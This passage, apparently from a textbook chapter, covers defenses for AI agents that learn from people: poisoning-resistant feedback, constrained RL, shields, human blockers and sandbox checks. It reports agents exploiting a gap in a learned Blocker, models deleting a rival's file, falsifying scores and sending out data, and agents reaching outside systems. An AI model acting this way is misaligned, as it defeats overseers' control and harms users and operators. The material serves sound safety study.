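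Checking the content of answers works even when the voting looks normal. Before training reinforces an answer, a reviewer can compare its factual claims with reliable sources, and a security scanner can examine any code. These checks should catch the examples in *LLM Hypnosis*. Developers should start with topics that have few voters, because at five minutes per answer, checking all 10,000 answers would take 833 hours, while checking the 250 on the rare topic would take about 21. Fact checks don't help with matters of taste, and they can reject true news that isn't in the sources yet.

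### Meta's attempt to separate helpers from trolls

In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), said that learning responsibly from the public would require algorithms that withstand adversarial users. Ju, Xu and colleagues compared several such algorithms in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022).

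Researchers trained a model to recognise unsafe messages using labels from simulated users, half of whom were trolls. To find the trolls, the researchers trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and looked for users' labels that disagreed with the predictions. They could then remove individual suspicious examples, remove everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both. The table gives the final model's error rate.

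| Method | Honest users only | Half are trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Half are trolls who mark subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Do both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at each user's whole record helped a good deal against the first kind of troll. But 46% of the examples the combined method flagged in that test were false alarms, and when all users were honest, every filter in the table made the model slightly worse.

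None of the methods improved on ordinary training against the trolls who marked subtle abuse as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. The same problem probably affects rare topics. If 80% of the 250 votes on a topic are hostile, a model trained on them will learn the false answer, and the filter may then discard the 50 honest votes as trolling.

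Meta later tried the approach on real feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users had adversarial or toxic conversations with it. They trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and it classified replies as good or bad with 80.7% accuracy. Removing users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised accuracy to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 labels from paid annotators gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered reactions to those labels gave 89.2%.

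Paid annotators also supplied the correct answers for this test, which favoured the model trained on their labels. Even so, a developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from paying for some trusted labels than from refining a troll filter. But paid annotators may not share users' needs or know the subjects users ask about.

### Medians and trimming

Another approach limits how far any one person can move the result, without deciding who is honest. Suppose ten people rate a feature of the agent's answers. Nine rate it 1 and one rates it −20. The mean is −1.1, so an agent that follows the mean avoids a feature that nine people like. The median is still 1, so following the median would avoid this mistake.

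*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in one existing method a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. It proposes estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median. Under certain assumptions about the data, raters then gain little by lying.

They also prove that if a method gives complete protection, so that lying never benefits any rater, then in the worst case the group gets at most 1/k of the benefit it could have had, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, the group could lose 90% of the benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which shows that a rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options.

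Medians also need careful design. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) finds that raters can still gain by misreporting when a simpler scheme takes the median separately for each prompt. No median helps when most raters lie, as happens on the rare topic.

Trimming discards the examples that could do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that an attacker has reversed up to K of the N choices in a dataset, a threat that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also analyses. For a simplified type of model, they calculate before training how much reversing each choice would change the training signal. This doesn't depend on which choices the attacker actually reversed. They then drop the K choices with the largest possible effect. If δ is the largest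 effect among the rest, then:

most the surviving reversals can shift the average signal = K·δ / (N − K)

With 10,000 choices and K = 200, this is about 2% of δ. The developer has to guess K, and if nobody attacked, the method throws away 200 influential honest choices. A softer version gives influential choices less weight instead of removing them. The limit applies to the average over all topics, so it may still allow a large change on one rare topic.

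### Safety rules that users cannot train

Some rules should not depend on feedback. In BlenderBot 3, a separate classifier checked each reply and replaced unsafe ones with a stock message, so a troll who taught the chatbot an insult would still have had to get it past the classifier. Such a rule covers only the harms its developers anticipated, and it needs maintenance. The original classifier scored 51 out of 100 on problems from real conversations, while a version retrained on labels from paid annotators scored 98. The comparison is unfair to the original because the test data included failures it had already let through.

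Crude rules can also make an agent much less useful. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller chatbot to give one stock reply in unsafe conversations, its safety score in the hardest of these conversations rose from about 60% to 99%, but the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 90% to 40%. They restored that share to 90%, with no loss of safety, by varying the stock reply and training the chatbot not to use it in harmless conversations.

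### When honest dissent looks like an attack

Filters based on agreement penalise honest people with unusual views. Suppose 3% of users speak a dialect in which a common phrase is an insult. They vote against the phrase while everyone else likes it, so the filter marks them as unreliable and may then ignore their other feedback too. Medians can also hide a minority's objections. If seven people rate an answer 1 and three people it harms rate it −10, the median is 1, although the mean is −2.3.

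People who behave badly can also give useful feedback. In BlenderBot 3's adversarial conversations, annotators approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of those that got no reaction. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback may be genuine, so excluding these users would throw away some honest votes.

Developers can reduce the damage by judging users' reliability on questions with known answers instead of by agreement with the majority. They can also compare the share of feedback the filter removes from each language group or region. If it removes 2% of feedback overall but 15% from speakers of one dialect, someone who knows the dialect should read what it removed. Ju and colleagues mention letting helpful users judge disputed cases, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism, though those users may share the majority's blind spots.

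Complaints and approval also need different thresholds. A few complaints could send an answer to a reviewer, while reinforcing an answer on a rare topic would require either a fact check or approval from many independent accounts. A small honest group could then get a harmful answer reviewed, and a small hostile group could waste reviewers' time but would find it much harder to teach the model a lie. When the disagreement is only about taste, the developer can adapt each person's version and leave the shared model unchanged.

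## Limiting what the agent may try while it learns

Even honest feedback comes only after the agent has acted, when a bad action has already affected somebody. Operators therefore also limit what the agent may try. They can cap the average harm, limit how much the agent experiments, filter out dangerous actions, have a person block them, or let the agent practise in a simulation. Each method assumes something different about the harm. The worse a single mistake would be, the less an operator can rely on a cap on average harm.

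### A limit on average harm

Constrained RL counts harm separately from reward. Each action can have a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The developer chooses the limit d. The usual way to enforce it, the Lagrangian method, puts a price on harm. The agent maximises reward − λ·cost, and after each round of training the system adjusts the price λ:

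λ ← max(0, λ + η·(cost − d))

Here the cost is the average from the latest round, and η sets how fast λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Learning λ is convenient because a developer can more easily say how many collisions per hundred trips are tolerable than how many deliveries one collision is worth.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that if the starting penalty for breaking the limit is too low, the agent may break it early on, and if the penalty is too high, the agent learns slowly. An agent that learns among people should start with a high penalty, since slow learning usually does less damage than breaking the limit.

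The penalty weight also reacts late, because it is a running total of past violations. Suppose the limit is 5 collisions per 100 trips, η is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0. If collisions jump from 5 to 9, the first update raises the weight only to 0.4. The weight keeps rising while the agent exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as collisions return to 5. The agent is then too cautious until the weight falls, after which collisions may climb again.

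Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this overshoot or oscillation in most of the environments of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Raising η shortened the delay, but the price then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. They replaced the rule with a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering that adds up three terms:

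λ = max(0, K_P·(cost − d) + K_I·(running total of cost − d) + K_D·(latest rise in cost))

The first term responds to the current excess, the middle term is the old rule, and the last responds to any rise in cost, even while the cost is still below the limit. The table shows the penalty weights under the old and new rules for the same invented series of collisions, with K_I = 0.1 and the other two constants at 0.2.

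| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 trips | 5 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Price under the plain rule | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Price under the PID rule | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The PID penalty reaches 2.0 in the first bad round, three rounds before the plain penalty does, and it falls faster once the danger has passed. In real training, the early rise would also have kept collisions from reaching 13.

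Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, which had to reach goals without touching hazards. Adding the first term reduced total violations during training in all four environments they compared, across a wide range of values for K_I. In a task for the four-legged robot, the last term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give people monitoring a live system more time to step in. They also found a way to keep the controller working when a developer changes the scale of the reward. Normally, if all rewards are multiplied by ten, the right penalty for each hazard contact is also ten times as high. When they rescaled the influence of hazard contacts to match that of reward at every update, learning was almost identical with rewards a tenth or ten times their original size.

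Later results are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and a plain Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering K_D from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate in one task from 51% to almost 100%, and in another the rate was almost 100% at every value tried. Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had less reason to make PID look good. Sensitivity to tuning is still a serious drawback when an agent learns from real people, because every badly tuned run exposes them to violations.

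### What an average permits

A perfect controller would still only keep the *average* cost at the limit. In one of the Safety Gym tasks, Stooke and colleagues set limits of 50 to 200 units of cost per episode, so a robot that touched hazards in every episode could still comply. *Saute RL* measured how unevenly the cost can fall when a simulated car learns to reach a goal:

| Method | Average cost per episode | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% of episodes cost at most |
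|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Training that focuses on the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID had a lower average than the plain method but a worse extreme. Sauté RL, which aims to keep almost every episode safe, did far better but earned about 3% less reward. Its average of 0.2 must still come from less than 1% of episodes, so those episodes have an average cost of at least 20 units.

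When harm falls on people, its uneven distribution is a matter of fairness as well as safety. Suppose a reminder app with 100 users may send an average of one unwanted prompt per user each week. It can meet this limit by sending 33 to each of three people and none to the other 97. Concentrating harm may even increase the agent's reward, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where a chatbot singled out the 2% of users who rewarded it. Newer methods may still limit only the average harm. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes another rule for adjusting the penalty for harm, and the method meets its limits on average harm in all six test settings.

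A developer can set a separate limit for each person or for the worst-off group. But one person supplies little data, so the app may annoy someone for weeks before it has evidence that it has exceeded that person's limit. Constrained RL therefore suits harms that are small, frequent and easy to count, and that the operator can accept while the agent learns to avoid them.

### A budget for experiments

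Many operators already have a tested behaviour that works reasonably well, and mainly want experiments not to lose too much compared with it. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new versions of its web page but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between actions whose average rewards are unknown. In the conservative version, the agent may experiment only while it is certain enough that its total reward will stay above a set fraction of what the default action would have earned.

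Before each experiment at round t, the agent makes a pessimistic calculation:

reward so far, at worst + reward of the new action, at worst ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and α is the largest loss the operator will accept. If the inequality fails, the agent uses the default action and checks again next time.

Suppose the default succeeds 80% of the time and the operator accepts a loss of 5%. The agent then needs an average of at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 per round. A new action with no known lower bound counts as 0, because it might never work. If the agent has used only the default so far, it gets these results:

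- At round 19, 18 × 0.80 + 0 = 14.40, which is below the required 19 × 0.76 = 14.44.
- At round 20, 19 × 0.80 + 0 = 15.20, which equals the required 20 × 0.76.

Each default round adds 0.04 to the agent's margin and each trial of the new action uses up 0.76, so the agent needs 19 default rounds for each trial and can first try the new action at round 20. If it makes k trials in 200 rounds, it needs 0.80 × (200 − k) ≥ 152, so k can be at most 10.

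The limit loosens as the agent gathers evidence. If the first ten trials all succeed, Wu and colleagues' simplest formula, adjusted for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a 95% confidence lower bound of about 0.3 on the action's success rate. The agent then needs about 12 default rounds to offset another trial, instead of 19.

Wu and colleagues prove that an agent loses much less in the worst case if it mixes saving and experimenting throughout than if it saves up the whole budget first and then experiments freely. The extra loss from being careful is inversely proportional to the permitted loss, α, so halving α roughly doubles the extra loss. In their simulations, with five actions and α at 10%, the careful agent eventually did almost as well as an unrestricted one. They also found that the agent can learn the default's success rate along the way with little further loss.

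The guarantee assumes that the worst possible trial only wastes one round. Suppose instead that a trial could do harm equal to the value of 100 successes. The same rule forbids it at first, but after 2,519 default rounds the agent has saved enough to try it:

2,519 × 0.80 − 100 = 1,915.2 = 2,520 × 0.76

If each round involves a different person, the rule has let successes with 2,519 people offset an injury to one. A budget is a sensible way to limit poor suggestions, but the operator has to exclude dangerous actions before the agent starts using it. Keeping a separate budget for each person also stops the agent from experimenting on whoever complains least.

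Two extensions bring the method closer to real agents. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the default action vary with the situation, as when a company already shows different pages to different visitors. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers actions with lasting effects, which make the guarantee much weaker. Returning to the default may not rebuild the budget at once. For example, a user who has tired of experimental prompts may ignore the usual ones for a while too. It is also impossible to guarantee that a learner will always collect at least as much reward as the default would have.

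### Filters that stop an action

When a harm must not happen even once, the system has to check each action before carrying it out. A shield is a filter that does this using either a rule or a model that predicts what the action would lead to. HeartSteps has a one-line shield, a rule against prompting people who are driving.

Gu and colleagues describe three ways to deal with an unsafe action. Suppose a robot one metre from a person must not approach faster than 0.5 metres per second, and its policy favours 0.8. Action masking removes speeds above 0.5 before the agent chooses. Action replacement lets the agent choose 0.8 and then substitutes a safe action, such as stopping. Action projection reduces 0.8 to the nearest safe speed, 0.5.

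The limit of 0.5 in this example comes from a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from an unsafe state. If the robot must stay 0.5 metres from a person, the function is its distance minus 0.5. The filter lets this margin shrink only in proportion to its size:

speed towards the person ≤ (distance − 0.5) per second

The robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1.0 metre away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. At 0.5 metres it has to stop. A robot that starts at 1.0 metre and always moves at the maximum permitted speed will be 0.68 metres away after one second and 0.52 metres away after three. If the filter acted only at 0.5 metres, the robot could arrive there at full speed and be unable to brake in time.

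This guarantee assumes that the person stands still and the sensors are accurate. If someone one metre away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second, which it cannot do with a wall behind it. If its sensor overstates the distance by 10 centimetres, the robot will stop only 40 centimetres from the person. Gu and colleagues point to similar weaknesses in published methods. One method guarantees safety only with an accurate model of the robot or a controller that follows commands perfectly. Another checks actions against a formally verified model, but allows unsafe actions when that model is wrong.

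A filter also affects what the agent learns. Suppose the agent proposes a speed of 0.8 and the filter lowers it to 0.5. If the developer records the harmless result as the outcome of 0.8, the agent will learn that 0.8 is safe. The records should contain the action the robot actually took, and the developer can also penalize the agent for proposing the unsafe one. Even then, an agent that has always trained behind a filter has never seen the consequences of unsafe actions, so later versions need the filter too.

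### A person who blocks, and a model that takes over

Someone who cannot write down a rule for danger may still recognise it in time to intervene. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, in which they declared certain events catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the move and replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

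The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block anything remotely suspicious, since a needless block does little harm compared with a missed catastrophe. The Blocker then replaced the overseer, and the agent went on learning at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, whereas unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level, the method reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate them.

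An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. The agent had a reason to die at the right moment, because this sent it back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. For 16 million frames, the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying. Then the agent found that it could move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably didn't recognise this position as dangerous because it looked unlike most of the game. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers found mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

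A learning agent tests its Blocker far more persistently than an ordinary user would, because training reinforces any rewarded action that the Blocker fails to block.

The team also tried penalties without blocking, and those agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting. Once an agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stopped collecting examples of the mistake. Its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that keeps learning after release can forget in the same way, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

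The largest obstacle is the human work. Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time as follows:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden move took about 4.4 hours of supervision, because the new agent tried the move about once every 166 observations and each observation took 0.8 seconds to watch. An agent that had already learned to avoid the move would try it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. Training a reliable Blocker therefore takes much more supervision with a fairly safe agent than with a reckless one, which is awkward for developers who release only agents that already behave well. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would take at least a year.

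Human blocking also requires a catastrophe that someone can prevent at the last moment, and the researchers chose only events of this kind. A person can stop a robot's arm but cannot read every command of a coding agent that runs thousands an hour. When a user slowly loses trust, there is no last moment at which to step in. One way to reduce the person's work is to involve them only in unfamiliar situations, as Frye and Feige (2019) do in *PARENTING*, where the agent pauses for approval (such requests are covered in the next section).

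### Learning about danger from imagined behaviour

Instead of waiting for the agent to attempt something dangerous, a developer can show people what it might do. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a method called ReQueST:

1. The system learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, using random behaviour or safe demonstrations.
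2. It uses this model to invent sequences of behaviour.
3. A person scores each step, and a reward model learns to predict the scores.
4. When the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts work in the real environment. It uses the two models to plan ahead and avoid actions with bad predicted results.

The system generates four kinds of behaviour. It looks for sequences where the reward model is least certain, because the person's answer will be most informative there. It also looks for sequences with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking before release, and for those with the lowest, which are likely to include dangers. Finally, it looks for unusual sequences, which cover situations that the other searches might miss.

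In a simple navigation test, the researchers put a trap in a corner that the agent had no reason to visit during training, then started it from that corner. With enough answers from a simulated user, ReQueST avoided the trap completely. Methods that had only collected experience on the way to the goal still crashed in most attempts. ReQueST also outperformed the alternatives in a car-racing game. All the users were simulated, and both environments were fairly simple.

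Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the test with real people. The agent saw an arena from its own viewpoint and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to stay safe. The researchers used these 160 hours of play to train a model that generates video of what would happen next. In two further batches of work, totalling ten hours, people scored 700 generated clips by drawing a curve that showed how good each moment was.

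The agent fell off the edge 3 to 20 times less often than an ordinary RL agent, counting accidents during training. Most of the remaining accidents were falls by the contractors as they explored. When the researchers removed the recordings of those falls and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe, so it did not need examples of real falls. It collected two of the three apples on average.

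The researchers still had to add a bonus by hand for eating an apple. Contractors had scored the clips by how close the agent was to an apple, so an agent that maximised the score would have stood next to one without eating it.

Preparing one agent for one small arena took 170 hours of human work. The method also assumes that the imagined world is accurate in its dangerous parts and that people can see the danger in a short clip. This is plausible for a cliff edge, but much less plausible when the danger is how someone might react, since accurate simulation of people is infeasible for many tasks, as Saunders and colleagues note.

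### Limits for language agents

A language agent's harmful actions are hard to list, because the same command can be harmless or disastrous. Suppose a user with a full disk asks the agent to free as much space as possible. The command that deletes temporary files, as the user wants, could also delete the only copy of their thesis. A filter that blocks all deletion would make the agent useless for this task.

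The request is one of 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark that Plaut (2026) used in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. One language model simulates whatever the agent is working with, such as a computer or medical records, so the agent can make its mistakes in a simulation, as with ReQueST. Another model scores the agent for safety and helpfulness. All 19 openly available models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more.

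Plaut trained four small models for safety and then for helpfulness, to see whether they would stay cautious. On average, they kept 84% of the gain in safety. For example, if a model trained only for helpfulness scored 1.0 on safety and one trained only for safety scored 2.0, a model trained for both would score 1.84.

This result is encouraging for operators who want to keep training a cautious agent, but it doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues, who found that safety data hardly restrained their chatbot. Their simulated users rewarded harmful behavior, whereas Plaut had removed safety from the definition of helpfulness, and safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated in the training data. Trained caution probably survives feedback unrelated to safety much better than feedback that rewards harm. Plaut's study also used a fixed dataset and simulated tools, with no live users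 and no filter.

Across the training methods, safer models were less helpful, and training for both safety and helpfulness at once produced only another compromise. Some models in the dataset had done well on both, for example by gathering information and then giving the user clear options, but the four trained models did not learn to do this.

Since trained caution is unreliable and nobody can list every harmful action, operators can list what the agent *may* do instead. A plan for a coding assistant that learns from its users might look like this:

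| Action | Limit while the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Reading the project | Free, except for passwords and access keys |
| Editing code | On a copy, which the user can accept or discard |
| Running programs | On an isolated machine, with limits on time, memory and disk space |
| Installing software | From a fixed list |
| Deleting data, sending messages, spending money or publishing | Never as an experiment, and only with a person's approval |

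With these permissions, most bad edits waste a few minutes of the user's time, and a set allowance can limit how many the agent risks. A cap on average harm can reduce frequent annoyances such as needless changes to unrelated files.

A learned Blocker could check commands that the fixed rules allow. The Road Runner failure suggests two precautions. People should regularly inspect a sample of the actions the Blocker allowed, because its dangerous mistakes are among them. They should also look at any action that has suddenly become more frequent, in case the agent has found a gap. An agent that updates every few hours could exploit a gap across all its users before a monthly review.

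### Checking that the agent is really isolated

A coding agent can do damage before anyone uses it, because training often involves running the code it writes to see whether it works. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary programming problems along with background information that might lead them to misbehave. In one scenario, the instructions described a developer called Bob, who feared that a rival team's new model would make his work worthless, and gave the location of that model's file. A model solved the problem correctly and added a line that deleted the file.

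When the instructions contained only such background and no hint to act on it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful at least once during training in 74.4% of cases. For the other seven models, the figure was between 3% and 29%. The researchers wrote the scenarios by hand to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training. Removing suggestive text from the instructions isn't enough, because in another test the information was only in files on the machine, and models found it and acted on it.

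The harmful actions in the study indicate what isolation has to cover. Models could falsify their recorded accuracy, alter test data or delete saved models, so the accuracy records, test data and saved models should be on a machine that the agent's code cannot write to. Models could also use up the processor, memory or disk, so each of these needs a fixed quota. Because they could send private data to an outside server, the machine running the agent's code should have no route to the internet and no real passwords. When several models trained side by side, some lowered a competitor's recorded score, so each model needs its own environment.

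In 2026, AI laboratories reported that agents in training or testing had reached real outside systems, so operators must check that the isolation works instead of trusting the design. They can run a short program with the agent's permissions that tries to overwrite the score file, fill the disk, read another agent's folder and contact an outside address by every available route, including the services that look up web addresses and those that supply software packages. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the set-up, since a new tool or package source can open a new route.

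An agent that learns from live users can't be fully isolated, because it has to interact with them. The operator can still separate serving users from training. The released version serves users under a fixed list of permissions, while the machine that trains its successor receives copies of the recorded interactions and has no connection to the users' systems.

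## Deciding when the agent should ask a person

The permissions suggested for a coding assistant require a person's approval before the agent deletes data or spends money. Most decisions are less serious, and few people would use an agent that asked about all of them. The operator has to weigh the attention each question takes up against the harm a wrong guess could do.

### A cost rule and its blind spot

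The simplest rule is to ask when

p × H > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, H is the harm a wrong guess would do, and c is the burden of asking.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant with two branches. The agent estimates a 10% chance that it has picked the wrong branch. A wrong booking would waste 30 minutes of the user's time, while answering a question would take one minute. Booking without asking would waste 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance of error were 2%, booking without asking would waste 0.6 minutes on average, so the agent should book.

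This assumes that the answer removes any chance of error. If a chance of error p′ remains, the agent should ask only when (p − p′) × H > c. But an answer is worth more if the agent can reuse it, as in Evans's model.

The rule fails when the agent is confidently wrong, because p is the agent's own estimate. If the agent puts the chance of error at 1% when it is really 10%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.3 minutes and books without asking. The rule also needs more precise estimates as the harm grows. If a mistake would waste 100 hours of work, a one-minute question is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 6,000, and nobody can check an estimate that small without many thousands of cases. For such actions, always requiring approval is safer than relying on a calculation.

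### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

An operator can correct for overconfidence by checking the agent's probabilities against cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

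1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them or stops the robot.

The system sets the threshold using calibration cases, for which the right option is already known. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. With N cases and an allowed error rate ε, the system sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. With 19 cases and 10% allowed error, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. A new case's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 positions among the 19 old ones, so it is no higher than the 18th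 smallest score at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.85. The system then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, two remain, so the robot asks a person. If it gives them 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, only one remains, so the robot acts.

Suppose the model had given the right option a probability of only 0.02 in two of the 19 cases. The 18th smallest score would be 0.98 and the threshold 0.02, so the robot would keep three options even in the second example, and ask. An overconfident model therefore makes the robot ask more often, and the guarantee holds however poor the model's probabilities are.

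KnowNo guarantees that the robot completes at least 90% of new tasks correctly, provided people answer its questions accurately. In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the other methods tested. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a slightly stricter threshold so that one calibration set could serve for many new tasks with 99% confidence. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by its worst step, because a robot's early actions affect the situations it meets later.

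The 90% is an average over all tasks, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting the wrong plate on the table. An operator can calibrate separately for dangerous tasks, with a lower error rate. But the formula requires at least 99 dangerous cases with known answers to limit the error rate to 1%.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Live learning undermines this assumption because people change what they ask for as they get used to the robot, and every update to the model can change its probabilities. Suppose that training on users' approval pushes the model's probabilities further apart, so that 0.55 and 0.30 become 0.88 and 0.08. The robot would then act under the old threshold instead of asking, although it has learned nothing about which bowl the person meant.

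The operator should therefore keep the calibration cases out of training, recalculate the threshold for every new version, and regularly replace old cases with recent ones. The new cases must include some where the robot acted without asking. If people label only the cases where it asked, the calibration set will leave out the robot's most confident mistakes.

### What a mentor has to be able to do

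A constant failure rate is tolerable for minor mistakes, such as broken plates, but not for irreparable harm. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe at each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all its decisions. At each step, the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. It never observes how close it came to catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

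The agent can apply those answers elsewhere because of an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor took an action in one situation, then taking it in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there, and any loss of safety is at most proportional to the difference between the two situations.

Even so, an agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it every time. The agent can do better if it knows what kind of pattern the mentor's behaviour follows, and if that pattern is simple enough for an ordinary learner to pick up when mistakes are harmless. For example, a mentor might always stop a robot when someone is closer than a certain distance, so the agent only has to learn that distance. For a rule like this, the proof also needs some randomness in the situations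 the agent meets. Plaut and colleagues prove that under these conditions, over a long enough period, the agent's total chance of catastrophe comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks falls to zero. This guarantee is for the long run, so an operator still has to find out how many questions the agent will need to ask in the first month.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead propose an agent that keeps many possible models of how the world works, each with a probability. The agent takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and a plan is disastrous only under the third. With a threshold of 95%, the agent ignores the third model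 because the first two add up to 96%, but with a threshold of 97% it includes the third and avoids the plan.

Cohen and Hutter's agent is likely to hand a decision to its mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do much better than the agent itself would in the worst case. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause a given kind of event that hasn't happened before, even if its designers didn't describe that event in advance. The proofs assume that one of the agent's models is true, and the agent's calculation is intractable in general.

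Both theories depend on a person who is available whenever the agent asks, understands the situation and acts safely. The agent may copy the mentor's bad habits, and in Cohen and Hutter's theory, an accident the mentor has already caused is no longer unprecedented. But the mentor doesn't have to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. So before a dangerous step, an agent has good reason to ask "What would you do here?" instead of "May I run this script?"

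### Choosing informative questions

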